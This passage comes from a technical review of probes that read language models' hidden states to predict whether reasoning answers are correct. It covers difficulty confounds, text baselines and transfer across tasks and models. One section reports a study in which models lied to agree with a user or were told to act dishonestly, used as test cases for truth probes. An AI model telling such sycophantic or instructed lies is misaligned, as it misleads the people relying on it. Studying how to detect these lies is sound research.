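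Difficulty remains a confound even with equal numbers of easy and hard questions. About 73% of the correct traces came from easy questions, compared with 18% of the incorrect ones. A score based only on whether the question was easy or hard would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.73 − 0.18)/2, or about 0.77, so difficulty could account for most of the probe's advantage over guessing.

David also scored the probe within each group. The AUROC was 0.77 on the easy questions and 0.72 on the hard ones after four tokens, and 0.84 and 0.76 after 32 tokens, so the probe detects more than the group label. But level 4 questions are easier than level 5 ones, and questions on the same level also differ, so the probe could still be detecting finer differences in difficulty. With only one trace per question, there is no way to check this. David's baselines, the model's uncertainty about its next token and the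 length of the text so far, don't settle it either, because neither measures how hard the question is.

Another problem is that David stopped every trace at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 traces reached that limit. Many of these were probably marked wrong because the model ran out of room, in which case the probe was partly predicting which questions need long solutions. A token limit can have a large effect on measured accuracy. Kirin, in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that 60.6% of a model's answers to school word problems were marked right with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the marking program could read were right.

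Bulut tested David's result on a public set of 128 MATH problems with 256 traces each from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which allows traces to be compared within a question. Bulut ran the stored text through a compressed copy of the model to recover the hidden states, and trained the same kind of probe on them. The pooled figures below use eight traces per problem. The within-question figures use all 256 traces for each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong traces to compare.

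| Tokens of the trace read | Pooled AUROC | Average AUROC within questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

At four tokens, the pooled result is almost the same as David's, but the within-question result is no better than guessing. The within-question result is based on 5,632 traces and has a narrow interval, from 0.466 to 0.527. This is strong evidence that probes like David's read the question rather than the attempt, at least at the start of the trace.

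It explains the later results less well. David's probe stayed near 0.8 past 100 tokens, while the pooled AUROC in Bulut's version had dropped to 0.59 by the sixteenth token. The two used different models and questions, which could account for some of the gap. David's token limit could also contribute, if the hidden states continued to reflect how long the solution would be.

A probe trained on many questions may also learn difficulty because it is the easiest pattern to find, and miss a weaker signal about the individual attempt. Bulut checked this by subtracting each question's average hidden state before training. The within-question AUROC was then 0.490 at four tokens, 0.556 at 32 (interval 0.522 to 0.588) and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Separate probes for each question found a strong signal at four tokens in only three of the 22 questions. In two of those three, the wrong traces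 were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the right ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered with hardly any reasoning.

These results don't cover the rest of a long trace. A hidden state taken just after an intermediate answer can reflect far more reasoning than one taken 4 or even 512 tokens in. Bulut accepts that the result could differ there, but predicts that a within-question test would substantially shrink the scores that Zhang and colleagues reported.

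### Right and wrong traces for the same question

Yuan, Su and colleagues, in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran a within-question test on complete traces. They had trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of each trace, using 100 MATH questions for training and 200 others for testing. For Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary chat model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95. The model's own stated confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, reached 0.67 because it was nearly as high for wrong traces (4.55 on average) as for right ones (4.87). Agreement among five sampled answers reached 0.82 but took five times as much generation.

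For the within-question test, they sampled five traces for each of 50 questions and kept the questions with both right and wrong traces. The probe's score here is its estimated probability of an error, so it should be higher for wrong traces. They report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation. The last column below converts d to an approximate AUROC, assuming that the scores of right and wrong traces follow bell curves of equal width.

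| Model | AUROC across questions | Questions with both outcomes | Average score, right traces | Average score, wrong traces | d | Approx. AUROC within questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.95 | 18 | 0.278 | 0.481 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 13 | 0.154 | 0.391 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 (cross-validated) | 18 | 0.454 | 0.502 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 24 | 0.363 | 0.561 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
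| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.85 | 14 | not given | not given | −0.30 | 0.42 |

For three of the four ordinary models, wrong traces scored clearly higher than right traces for the same question, so question difficulty can't fully explain the results for those models. It may still explain much of them, since the Qwen2.5-3B probe drops from 0.95 across questions to roughly 0.65 within a single question.

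R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model in the table, did not show the effect. Its d is slightly negative, meaning that correct traces had marginally higher error scores, but chance could easily produce this difference (p = 0.447). Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model was right too often to leave enough questions with both outcomes. With only 14 such questions, the test could miss a moderate effect, but the small number doesn't fully explain the result, since Qwen2.5-7B had only 13 and still showed one of the larger effects. The limits on trace length, 512 or 1,024 tokens depending on the experiment, are also very tight for a reasoning model, so some of its "wrong" traces may just be unfinished.

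Inconsistencies in the paper make its figures harder to rely on. The text gives effect sizes of 0.55 to 0.83 for the ordinary models, but this range omits the 0.13 for Qwen2.5-14B, and the largest value in the table is 0.69. The AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B on the full trace is 0.95 in a table based on 200 questions and 0.80 in one based on 89. The claim that the first reasoning step gives 98% of full-trace performance depends on the lower figure, and the share would be 83% if compared with 0.95.

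The best positive result for a model trained to reason comes from Kirin's work on the looped model Ouro. After a first comparison across questions, Kirin again probed the first 48 tokens, this time on 1,164 harder logic questions. Among 73 held-out pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, with an interval of 64% to 83%. A baseline that used token probabilities and facts about the question did so 52% of the time.

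In comparisons across questions on the same set, adding the hidden states to a baseline of only token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also accounted for difficulty, using six facts about the question such as prompt length and the number of steps in the proof, the gain was 0.053 and the interval just included zero.

The within-question result has not yet been replicated. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs on school word problems, and in 57% of 102 pairs on another version of Ouro. Both intervals include 50%. On the logic questions, the signal was concentrated in pairs where the wrong answer came sooner, so the probe may be detecting how soon the model will commit to an answer rather than whether the answer is right.

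### Visible wording

If a text-only classifier predicts correctness as well as a probe, the hidden states may carry no information about correctness beyond what the model has written. Yuan and colleagues argue that they carry much more. On the first reasoning step of Qwen2.5-3B, their probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a text classifier. They call this difference a "concealment gap" and conclude that the hidden states contain information about errors that the model doesn't mention.

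The comparison is unfair. The text classifier was trained on the first step alone, while the hidden state at the end of that step also reflects the question. If the question predicts success well, the probe has an advantage unrelated to concealment. The classifier was also simple, weighing individual words and ignoring their order. The 0.79 appears both in a table based on 89 questions and in one based on 200, so it isn't clear that the two methods were scored on the same traces.

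Kirin's results show that the comparison between probe and text depends heavily on which text classifier is used. On the first set of logic questions, where a word-based classifier scored well below the probe, a language model fine-tuned on the prompt and the same 48 tokens scored 0.770, close to the probe's 0.758. A different fine-tuned model scored only 0.552. The better model fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, so it isn't a dependable benchmark. On the second set, that model scored 0.72 within questions, close to the probe's 0.74, and even the word-based classifier picked the right answer in 75% of pairs. For that set, nearly everything the probe used within questions seems to have been available in the text.

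The largest test on long reasoning traces is in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, by Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues. They used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, with four traces for almost every problem, and kept all traces for a given problem in either the training set or the test set. Their text baseline used eleven features, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and the number and length of sentences. Their probe was a small transformer that read the hidden states of the whole trace, so it was far more powerful than a linear probe.

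| AUROC for the final answer | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text features | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hidden-state probe, after controls | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Before evaluating the probes, Subhnil and colleagues decided that a probe must beat the best text baseline by 0.05 AUROC to count as using information in the hidden states. This probe missed that threshold on both models. Adding its score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so it did contribute some information. But eleven crude features of the wording came within 0.04 of the probe, which has more than 15 million parameters. This suggests that the visible text of a long trace reveals a lot about whether the answer is correct.

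For the last row of the table, they removed whatever part of the probe's score they could predict from trace length, the problem's difficulty rating, its source, and the length and form of the answer. What remained of the score still had an AUROC of 0.72 or 0.73, which is good evidence that the probe reads more than these five variables. But a dataset's difficulty rating only roughly matches how hard a problem is for a particular model, so some of the remaining signal may still reflect difficulty.

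Another of their results counts against difficulty as the full explanation. They restarted the models from many points in each wrong trace, including the very beginning. For some questions, almost no restart from the beginning reached the right answer, so these questions were close to impossible for that model. A probe that read only difficulty should give wrong traces on those questions the lowest scores. Instead, the Qwen3-8B probe gave 80% of them at least an even chance of being right, compared with only 47% of the wrong traces where the model could still reach the right answer from every point tested. The probe is plausibly detecting something like the model's confidence, which can be high on a problem the model can't solve and low on one it nearly solves.

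### Position in the trace

Hidden states also contain information about how far through a trace the model is. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided mathematics traces from three small reasoning models into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify which part a token came from. The probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, depending on the model and layer, compared with 10% for guessing. The best probe was off by about one part on average. On traces longer than 16,000 tokens, which the probes were not trained on, accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%.

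Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that the probes may be picking up the token's position and the usual length of a trace rather than progress towards the solution. Either could also help a correctness probe. A token far into a trace probably belongs to a hard question, since models write more on those. Within a trace, later answers may be right more often because the model has had time to correct itself.

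That second route is a problem for within-question tests as well. Suppose that on every question the intermediate answers in the first half of a trace are right 30% of the time, and those in the second half 70% of the time, with equal numbers in each half. A probe that could only tell the two halves apart would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0.70, even when comparing answers to the same question. A controller that relied on such a probe would in effect stop after a fixed share of the trace.

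No one has shown that correctness probes take this shortcut, and there is a little evidence that they do more. Subhnil and colleagues studied wrong traces that lost their chance of recovery partway through, and located the step where this happened. Their probe gave lower scores at this step than at other steps of the same trace. When they compared this step only with steps at a similar relative position, the drop remained for Qwen3-8B, but they detected no difference for Qwen3-4B, which had about a tenth as many traces.

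### What a convincing study needs

To show that a probe reads correctness, researchers need to compare right and wrong intermediate answers to the same question at similar points in the trace. None of the studies above does this on a reasoning model's full traces. The tests that compare answers to the same question cover either the opening tokens or the end of traces that a tight length limit may have cut short.

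A study to test whether difficulty or wording explains a probe's success would sample several traces per question, with a token limit high enough for nearly all of them to finish, and keep all traces for a question in either the training set or the test set. It should train at least one probe with each question's average hidden state removed, as Bulut did, so that difficulty can't hide a weaker signal. The text baseline should be a fine-tuned language model that reads the question and exactly the same tokens as the probe. A second baseline should read only the question. If the probe beats both and still ranks correct answers above wrong ones to the same question, difficulty and wording are unlikely to explain its success.

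The test would also have to be larger than most so far. Kirin's 73 pairs came from 43 questions and gave an interval of about ±10 percentage points. Halving that interval would take around four times as many questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, or about 170. Only 130 of Kirin's 1,164 questions had both right and wrong answers in four samples, so at that rate researchers would need to start with about 1,500 questions. They could start with fewer by taking more samples per question or by choosing questions that the model gets right about half the time.

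A probe that fails this test could still give a controller a good estimate of difficulty, which helps it divide a budget among questions. Deciding when to stop a particular trace, however, depends on the within-question result, which is still mostly missing for reasoning models.

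## Transfer tests: from one topic, dataset or model to another

A controller for general use will receive questions unlike those its probe was trained on. On these questions, the probe may rank wrong answers above right ones, or it may rank answers well but give probabilities that are much too high or too low. If the language model changes, the probe's weights may not fit the new model's hidden states at all. These failures need different repairs. Most of the evidence about these failures comes from short answers and ready-made statements, and much less comes from reasoning traces.

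### From mathematics to logic puzzles and back

For all six of their reasoning models, Zhang and colleagues tested the GSM8K, MATH and KnowLogic probes on datasets they were not trained on. They used AIME only as a test set. The table gives the AUROCs for three of the models and the average over all six.

| Trained on | Tested on | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B | Average of six |
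|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | MATH | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| MATH | GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | AIME | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| MATH | AIME | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| KnowLogic | GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| KnowLogic | MATH | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| KnowLogic | AIME | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | KnowLogic | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
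| MATH | KnowLogic | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Their appendix also gives the difference between each transfer score and the within-dataset score. Because of the copying error described earlier, those differences all use R1-Distill-Llama-8B's within-dataset scores, so for the other five models only the transfer scores are usable.

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, probes worked nearly as well when moved between the two easier mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH. The probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH, compared with 0.84 for the probe trained on MATH. On GSM8K, the MATH probe (0.83) did as well as the GSM8K probe (0.82).

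Both mathematics probes did badly on KnowLogic, but even the probe trained on KnowLogic reached only 0.67, so the puzzles are hard for any probe on this model. Guessing gives 0.5, so the KnowLogic probe beat guessing by 0.17. The MATH probe beat it by 0.13, about three quarters as much, and the GSM8K probe by about a third as much. On MATH, the KnowLogic probe beat guessing by 0.24, about 70% of the MATH probe's 0.34.

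Zhang and colleagues conclude that their probes do not transfer stably between logic and mathematics, and show that hidden states from the puzzles cluster separately from the mathematical ones. Transfer looks better in the averages across six models, where probes trained on KnowLogic scored 0.81 on MATH, close to the 0.84 of probes trained on GSM8K. Whatever the KnowLogic probes detect in puzzle traces therefore seems to accompany correct answers in mathematics too.

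Transfer was strongest for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Its AIME scores are based on only 104 answers to 25 questions, but its other six scores are also good, at 0.72 to 0.89. Model size alone doesn't explain this, since R1-Distill-Llama-70B is more than twice as large and its nine scores range from 0.62 to 0.88.

QwQ-32B has the worst score in the table, 0.55 for a probe trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K. But its MATH probe did well on AIME, and its 0.76 on KnowLogic is the highest there for any mathematics probe. GSM8K seems to be a poor test for this model, since even the probe trained on GSM8K identified hardly any of the wrong answers. The marking program marked roughly a fifth of QwQ-32B's intermediate answers on GSM8K wrong, which is a lot for such a strong model. It may have mistaken some partial results for attempts at the final answer. QwQ-32B's training through reinforcement learning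 may also contribute, but one model isn't enough to show it.

If a probe works on a new dataset, its success there can't come from cues that exist only in the old one, such as a phrase common in GSM8K solutions. The probe may still be detecting how hard a question is rather than whether the answer is correct, because all four datasets have easier and harder questions.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

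Transfer worsened calibration more than ranking. On AIME, the R1-Distill-Llama-8B probe trained on AIME had a calibration error of 0.10. The error was 0.25 for the probe trained on GSM8K, 0.28 for the one trained on MATH and 0.31 for the one trained on KnowLogic, which ranked the answers as well as the AIME probe did.

A drop in the model's accuracy, from about 70% on MATH test questions to about 12% on AIME, probably explains much of this. Calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between a probe's average output and the model's accuracy, so the MATH probe's average output was at least 0.67 on MATH and at most 0.40 on AIME. Its outputs fell on the harder questions, but not nearly enough to match the model's accuracy.

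If only the share of right answers changes, from π to π′, there is an exact correction. Write the odds of a probability p as p/(1 − p). Then

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Suppose a probe is well calibrated on MATH, where 70% of answers are right, and gives a score of 0.85 to an answer on AIME, where 12% are right. A score of 0.85 means odds of 5.67. To correct for the difference in base rates, we multiply these odds by (0.12/0.88)/(0.70/0.30), or 0.058, which gives odds of 0.33 and a probability of 0.25. A controller with a threshold of 0.85 would stop at this answer, although it is probably wrong. The correction assumes that right answers produce the same kinds of hidden state in both datasets, and that wrong answers do too, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

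The results for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fit this explanation well. Only 21% of its KnowLogic training answers were right. The probe trained on them had calibration errors of 0.36 on GSM8K and 0.34 on MATH, where more than half of the test answers were right, but only 0.05 on AIME, where about 15% were right. The probe's AUROC on AIME was a mediocre 0.68, so a transferred probe can also be well calibrated without ranking answers well.

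Platt scaling is a common way to correct a transferred probe's probabilities using some labelled answers from the new dataset. If z is the probe's total before the sigmoid, the corrected probability is sigmoid(a·z + c), with a and c fitted to those answers. Fitting two numbers takes far fewer examples than fitting thousands of weights. As long as a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't improve a poor ranking. It would therefore do little for QwQ-32B's MATH probe on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues did not try it on their transferred probes.

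A developer with no labels from a new dataset can use labeled data from several older datasets to set a cautious threshold. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tried this with seven question-answering datasets in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, training a probe on six and testing it on the seventh. They wanted the probe to accept at most 30% of wrong answers.

| Method for setting the threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile of tests | Right answers accepted, average |
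|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from the scores of labelled examples. The standard version met the target on average but missed it badly on some datasets, because its guarantee holds only when new questions resemble the labelled ones. The version designed for several tasks was much safer, but it accepted only about a quarter of the correct answers, so a controller that used it would miss most of its chances to stop early.

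### The angle between two probes

A linear probe's weights form a vector w, which points in some direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers often compare two probes for the same model and layer by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors:

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·w_B) / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖)

The cosine between two probes is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two random vectors of 3,584 numbers, the size of a hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B, almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero.

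Azizian and colleagues probed the last tokens of short answers that three chat models had generated. Probes transferred well among the three datasets that test general knowledge (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA). Transfer was weaker between these datasets and the biology and two mathematics datasets. The cosine similarity between two probes was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ but below 0.5 for most pairs, and pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better (r = 0.59). They conclude that models have separate "geometries of truth" for different tasks.

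Calling these directions orthogonal is a stretch. A cosine of 0.4 is far above what two unrelated vectors would give, so many of the pairs may have quite a lot in common. A simplified model shows how much ranking a given cosine should preserve. Suppose that right and wrong answers in dataset B have bell-curve distributions with the same spread in every direction, and that B's own probe points from the average wrong answer to the average right one. If probe A has a cosine of k with probe B, then

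AUROC of A on B = Φ(k × Φ⁻¹(AUROC of B on B))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If probe B has an AUROC of 0.90, a probe with a cosine of 0.5 should reach 0.74. That is a real loss, but still well above guessing.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which set most of their weights to exactly zero. For most pairs of datasets, the non-zero weights overlapped by less than 15%. This figure can understate how much the probes have in common, because when several inputs carry the same information, sparse training keeps only one or two of them, and which ones it keeps can be almost arbitrary.

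Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found probes that transferred worse than guessing. They tested eleven base and chat models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, on ready-made answers. Their main dataset, TruthfulQA, has both correct and incorrect answers to each of its questions about common misconceptions, so question difficulty can't explain the within-dataset AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. When they applied the TruthfulQA probes to HaluEval, which combines a question, a passage and an answer, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.47. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and its absolute cosine similarity with the TruthfulQA probe was only 0.08.

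Cho and colleagues interpret this as a correctness signal that is present but points in another direction. Orthogonality alone can't explain the result, because orthogonal directions should give an AUROC of 0.5. Even with a cosine of −0.08, the formula above gives 0.43, not 0.18, so the assumption of equal spread in every direction must be badly wrong.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a measure that drops this assumption. Their main model, the chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, has hidden states of 8,192 numbers, but nearly all the variation in their data lies along fewer than 100 directions. The ordinary cosine counts every direction equally, including those in which the hidden states barely vary. They instead use the Mahalanobis cosine:

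(w_A·Σw_B) / (√(w_A·Σw_A) √(w_B·Σw_B))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each number in the hidden states varies and how the numbers vary together. This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

For example, suppose each hidden state consists of two independent numbers, with variances of 400 and 1. Probe A has weights (1, 5) and probe B has (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 25)/26 = −0.92, so they seem to be near opposites. But the first number accounts for most of the variance in both scores, so the scores have a correlation of (400 − 25)/(400 + 25) = 0.88, and the probes would rank most answers in nearly the same order.

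The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between Ying and colleagues' datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is partly expected, because each dataset's own probe had an AUROC above 0.95, so any probe with closely matching scores will nearly always rank the answers well too. Developers also can't use the measure to predict transfer to a new dataset until they have trained a probe on that dataset. The result does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence that two tasks have separate signals. The low AUROCs that Azizian and colleagues found between tasks are better evidence.

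### Training on several datasets at once

Azizian and colleagues found that training one probe on several datasets, which might isolate the signal they share, didn't help much. When they trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, the AUROC was well below that of a probe trained on the seventh. A more complex system that chose among 16 small neural networks did no better. A weighted combination of the six other datasets' probes also fell short, even with the weights chosen to work best on the seventh.

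Cho and colleagues got a much better result with four datasets: TruthfulQA, SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (factual claims). They trained each joint probe on three datasets and tested it on the fourth. The table gives average AUROCs on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on the three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
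| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The two smaller GPT-2 models gained little, as did GPT-2 Large. All the models under a billion parameters were base models, and all the larger ones had been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show whether size or instruction training made the difference.

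The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Azizian and colleagues set a high standard for joint training by comparing it with a probe trained on the target dataset. Cho and colleagues compared joint training with a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, whose deliberately misleading questions may make it an unusually bad source. Adding other datasets could have helped simply because one of them resembled the target. The tasks also differed, since Azizian and colleagues included mathematics and biology.

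Azizian and colleagues used answers that the models had generated, while Cho and colleagues supplied them. This difference matters more for reasoning models, because the intermediate answers in a reasoning trace are also the model's own. A supplied wrong answer may be one the model would never have produced, and a probe could detect that mismatch instead of the error. This cue is usually missing when the model generated the wrong answer itself, so Azizian and colleagues' less encouraging result is probably the better guide for reasoning models.

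Ying and colleagues argue that both general and specific truth directions exist. They used true and false statements from five domains: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one domain transferred well to the others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counted as the lie. A single probe trained on all the domains, including the two kinds of lying, did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists even where probes trained on one domain fail to find it.

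That conclusion depends on what "general" means. Suppose right and wrong answers differ only in the first number of the hidden state for task 1, and only in the second number for task 2. A probe that adds the two numbers will work on both tasks, although the tasks have no signal in common, and it will fail on a task that uses a third number. Azizian and colleagues found signs of this when the summed weights of their seven separate probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets. Ying and colleagues accept that their general direction might be such a combination. When they pushed a model's hidden states along it, the model's preference for correct answers weakened slightly, whereas pushing along most of the specific directions strengthened it.

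They have other evidence for a spectrum, however. They repeatedly trained a probe on all domains and removed its direction from the hidden states. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate across the domains. After they had removed the shared directions, new probes still worked well on their own domain but were close to guessing on the others. So a single probe can read only part of the signal across many domains. A developer who wants a probe for many topics should train it on as many of them as possible, but good results on those topics don't guarantee good results on one left out.

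### Layers, prompts and harder statements

Some transfer failures depend on which layer the probe reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones at every layer of four small chat models. At layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was already almost perfect on other statements of that form. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always scored a false statement above a true one.

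A probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together would produce this result, because it would be right about "Paris is in France" and wrong about "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, the probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements, which suggests that the model had combined the fact with the negation by that point.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, also tested transfer from plain statements to negated ones, and attributed failures to the model's limited capability. Their probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than chance would pass. They also chose a single layer for each model, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues found that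 at this layer of the chat version, the hidden states still reflect a sentence's form about as strongly as its truth, so a later layer might have given better transfer without a more capable model.

Layer choice doesn't explain every failure to transfer. Azizian and colleagues got similar results at the last layer and at three quarters of the model's depth. Zhang and colleagues used only the last layer, so their results don't show whether probes on reasoning traces would transfer better from an earlier layer.

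Transfer also got worse as statements became harder to check. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims that exactly two of two named cities are in a given country, and tested it on similar claims about five cities. Its AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city claims. In arithmetic, probes trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones. With one version of the prompt, even a probe trained on the three-operation equations reached only 0.59, so the poor results were partly due to a weak signal.

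These results may not carry over to reasoning traces. The chat models had to check each equation as they read it, without writing out any steps. A reasoning model usually writes out the intermediate steps and sometimes checks the answer by another method, so its hidden state after an answer could indicate more clearly whether the answer is correct. Poulis and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings hold for reasoning models.

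Poulis and colleagues also tested the effect of the prompt. When they put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction of the probe trained with the question was almost orthogonal to that of the probe trained without it in the early and middle layers. The question also improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements without the question and 1.0 with it. A change in a system's prompt could therefore break a working probe. Inserting such a question after each intermediate answer might also improve transfer and would add a few tokens, but the study tested only single statements.

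### From trivia to mathematics

Cencerrado and Hawthorne tested their trivia probe, which reads the hidden state before the answer begins, on other subjects. Its weights are the average hidden state for questions the model went on to answer correctly minus the average for questions it got wrong:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

They trained on TriviaQA and compared the probe with the model's own stated confidence and with classifiers trained on embeddings of the question from a separate OpenAI model. One of these classifiers did slightly better than the probe on TriviaQA, but the probe usually did much better on other subjects. The ranges below cover the models tested.

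| Test questions | Probe's AUROC advantage over the best alternative |
|---|---|
| Birth years of notable people | 0.10–0.22 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.05–0.18 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.04–0.15 |
| Simple sums | 0.28–0.39 |
| GSM8K word problems | no method predicted well |

The text classifiers seem to have learned which trivia topics the model was good at, which doesn't help predict whether it will get a birth year right. The probe learned something about the model's own state that also applied to other kinds of recall.

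The trivia probe worked on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?" but failed on word problems that take several steps. This result is more specific than the paper's summary, which says that transfer falters on mathematical reasoning. Poulis and colleagues similarly found that probes transferred well to simple facts from one-operation arithmetic, but less well from longer calculations. A one-step sum may be close to recall for these models, while success on a word problem depends on work the model hasn't yet done when the probe reads the hidden state.

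Cencerrado and Hawthorne's probe stayed close to chance on GSM8K no matter how many TriviaQA questions they trained it on. The probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, which were trained on mathematics and programming questions, did better, so a developer who wants to predict success on word problems should collect labels from word problems.

Cencerrado and Hawthorne's six models included R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for which Zhang and colleagues reported good transfer scores. The two results don't conflict, because Cencerrado and Hawthorne prompted it like an ordinary chat model and probed it before it answered. Reasoning traces on different subjects also share features, such as repeated checks and several attempts that agree, which a probe could use on both puzzles and mathematics.

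### A different model

A probe trained on one model has little chance of working on another. The two models' hidden states often differ in length, so the probe's weights may not fit. Even where the lengths match, the numbers at a given position have no shared meaning, because nothing makes two separately trained models arrange them in the same way. Shuffling the positions throughout a model, and rearranging its parameters to match, would leave every answer unchanged but make a probe trained before the shuffle useless.

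Cho and colleagues applied a probe trained on GPT-2 to the larger GPT-2 Medium and got an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2 Medium itself. A probe trained on GPT-2 Medium and applied to GPT-2 got 0.50. Transfer between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B, after projecting both sets of hidden states to a common size, gave an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.48. The probes' weights did not carry over between models, but the signal had the same general form in all eleven models tested, with correctness easiest to read from only two to eight dimensions.

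Updating a model can also make probes transfer less well between tasks. Ying and colleagues trained separate probes on base models and on the chat versions made from them. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on factual, logical and other plain statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on lies told to please the user, compared with 0.59 in the chat version. Further training had changed how the signals for different tasks relate to each other, so a developer would need to repeat any transfer tests after an update. An update can also change which questions the model gets right. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that probes detect a kind of difficulty that is specific to each model and differs from what humans find difficult.

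Training a new probe fixes poor transfer to a new model and bad ranking on a new topic, and it may not take many labels. With GPT-2 on TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.60 from five labelled answers, 0.69 from 25 and 0.76 from 100. They describe the result from 25 as 90% of the full-data value, but its gain over chance (0.5) is nearer three quarters of the full-data gain. Cencerrado and Hawthorne found that 160 trivia questions were enough for a robust probe, and that 2,560 worked as well as all 48,540.

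Training a probe on reasoning traces would probably take more labelled answers than these figures suggest, because intermediate answers from the same trace are not independent. Zhang and colleagues found in a pilot experiment that limiting each training set to 1,000 questions did no harm, but they don't report how much smaller the sets could have been.

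## Experiments that cut the reasoning short or alter the hidden states

Researchers can edit a model's hidden states to test whether it uses the signal that a probe detects, or cut its reasoning trace short to test whether the later part affects the answer. In both cases, they see what the model then answers. Experiments that edit hidden states are much harder to interpret than those that cut traces short, which have given fairly clear results.

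### Cutting a trace after every sentence

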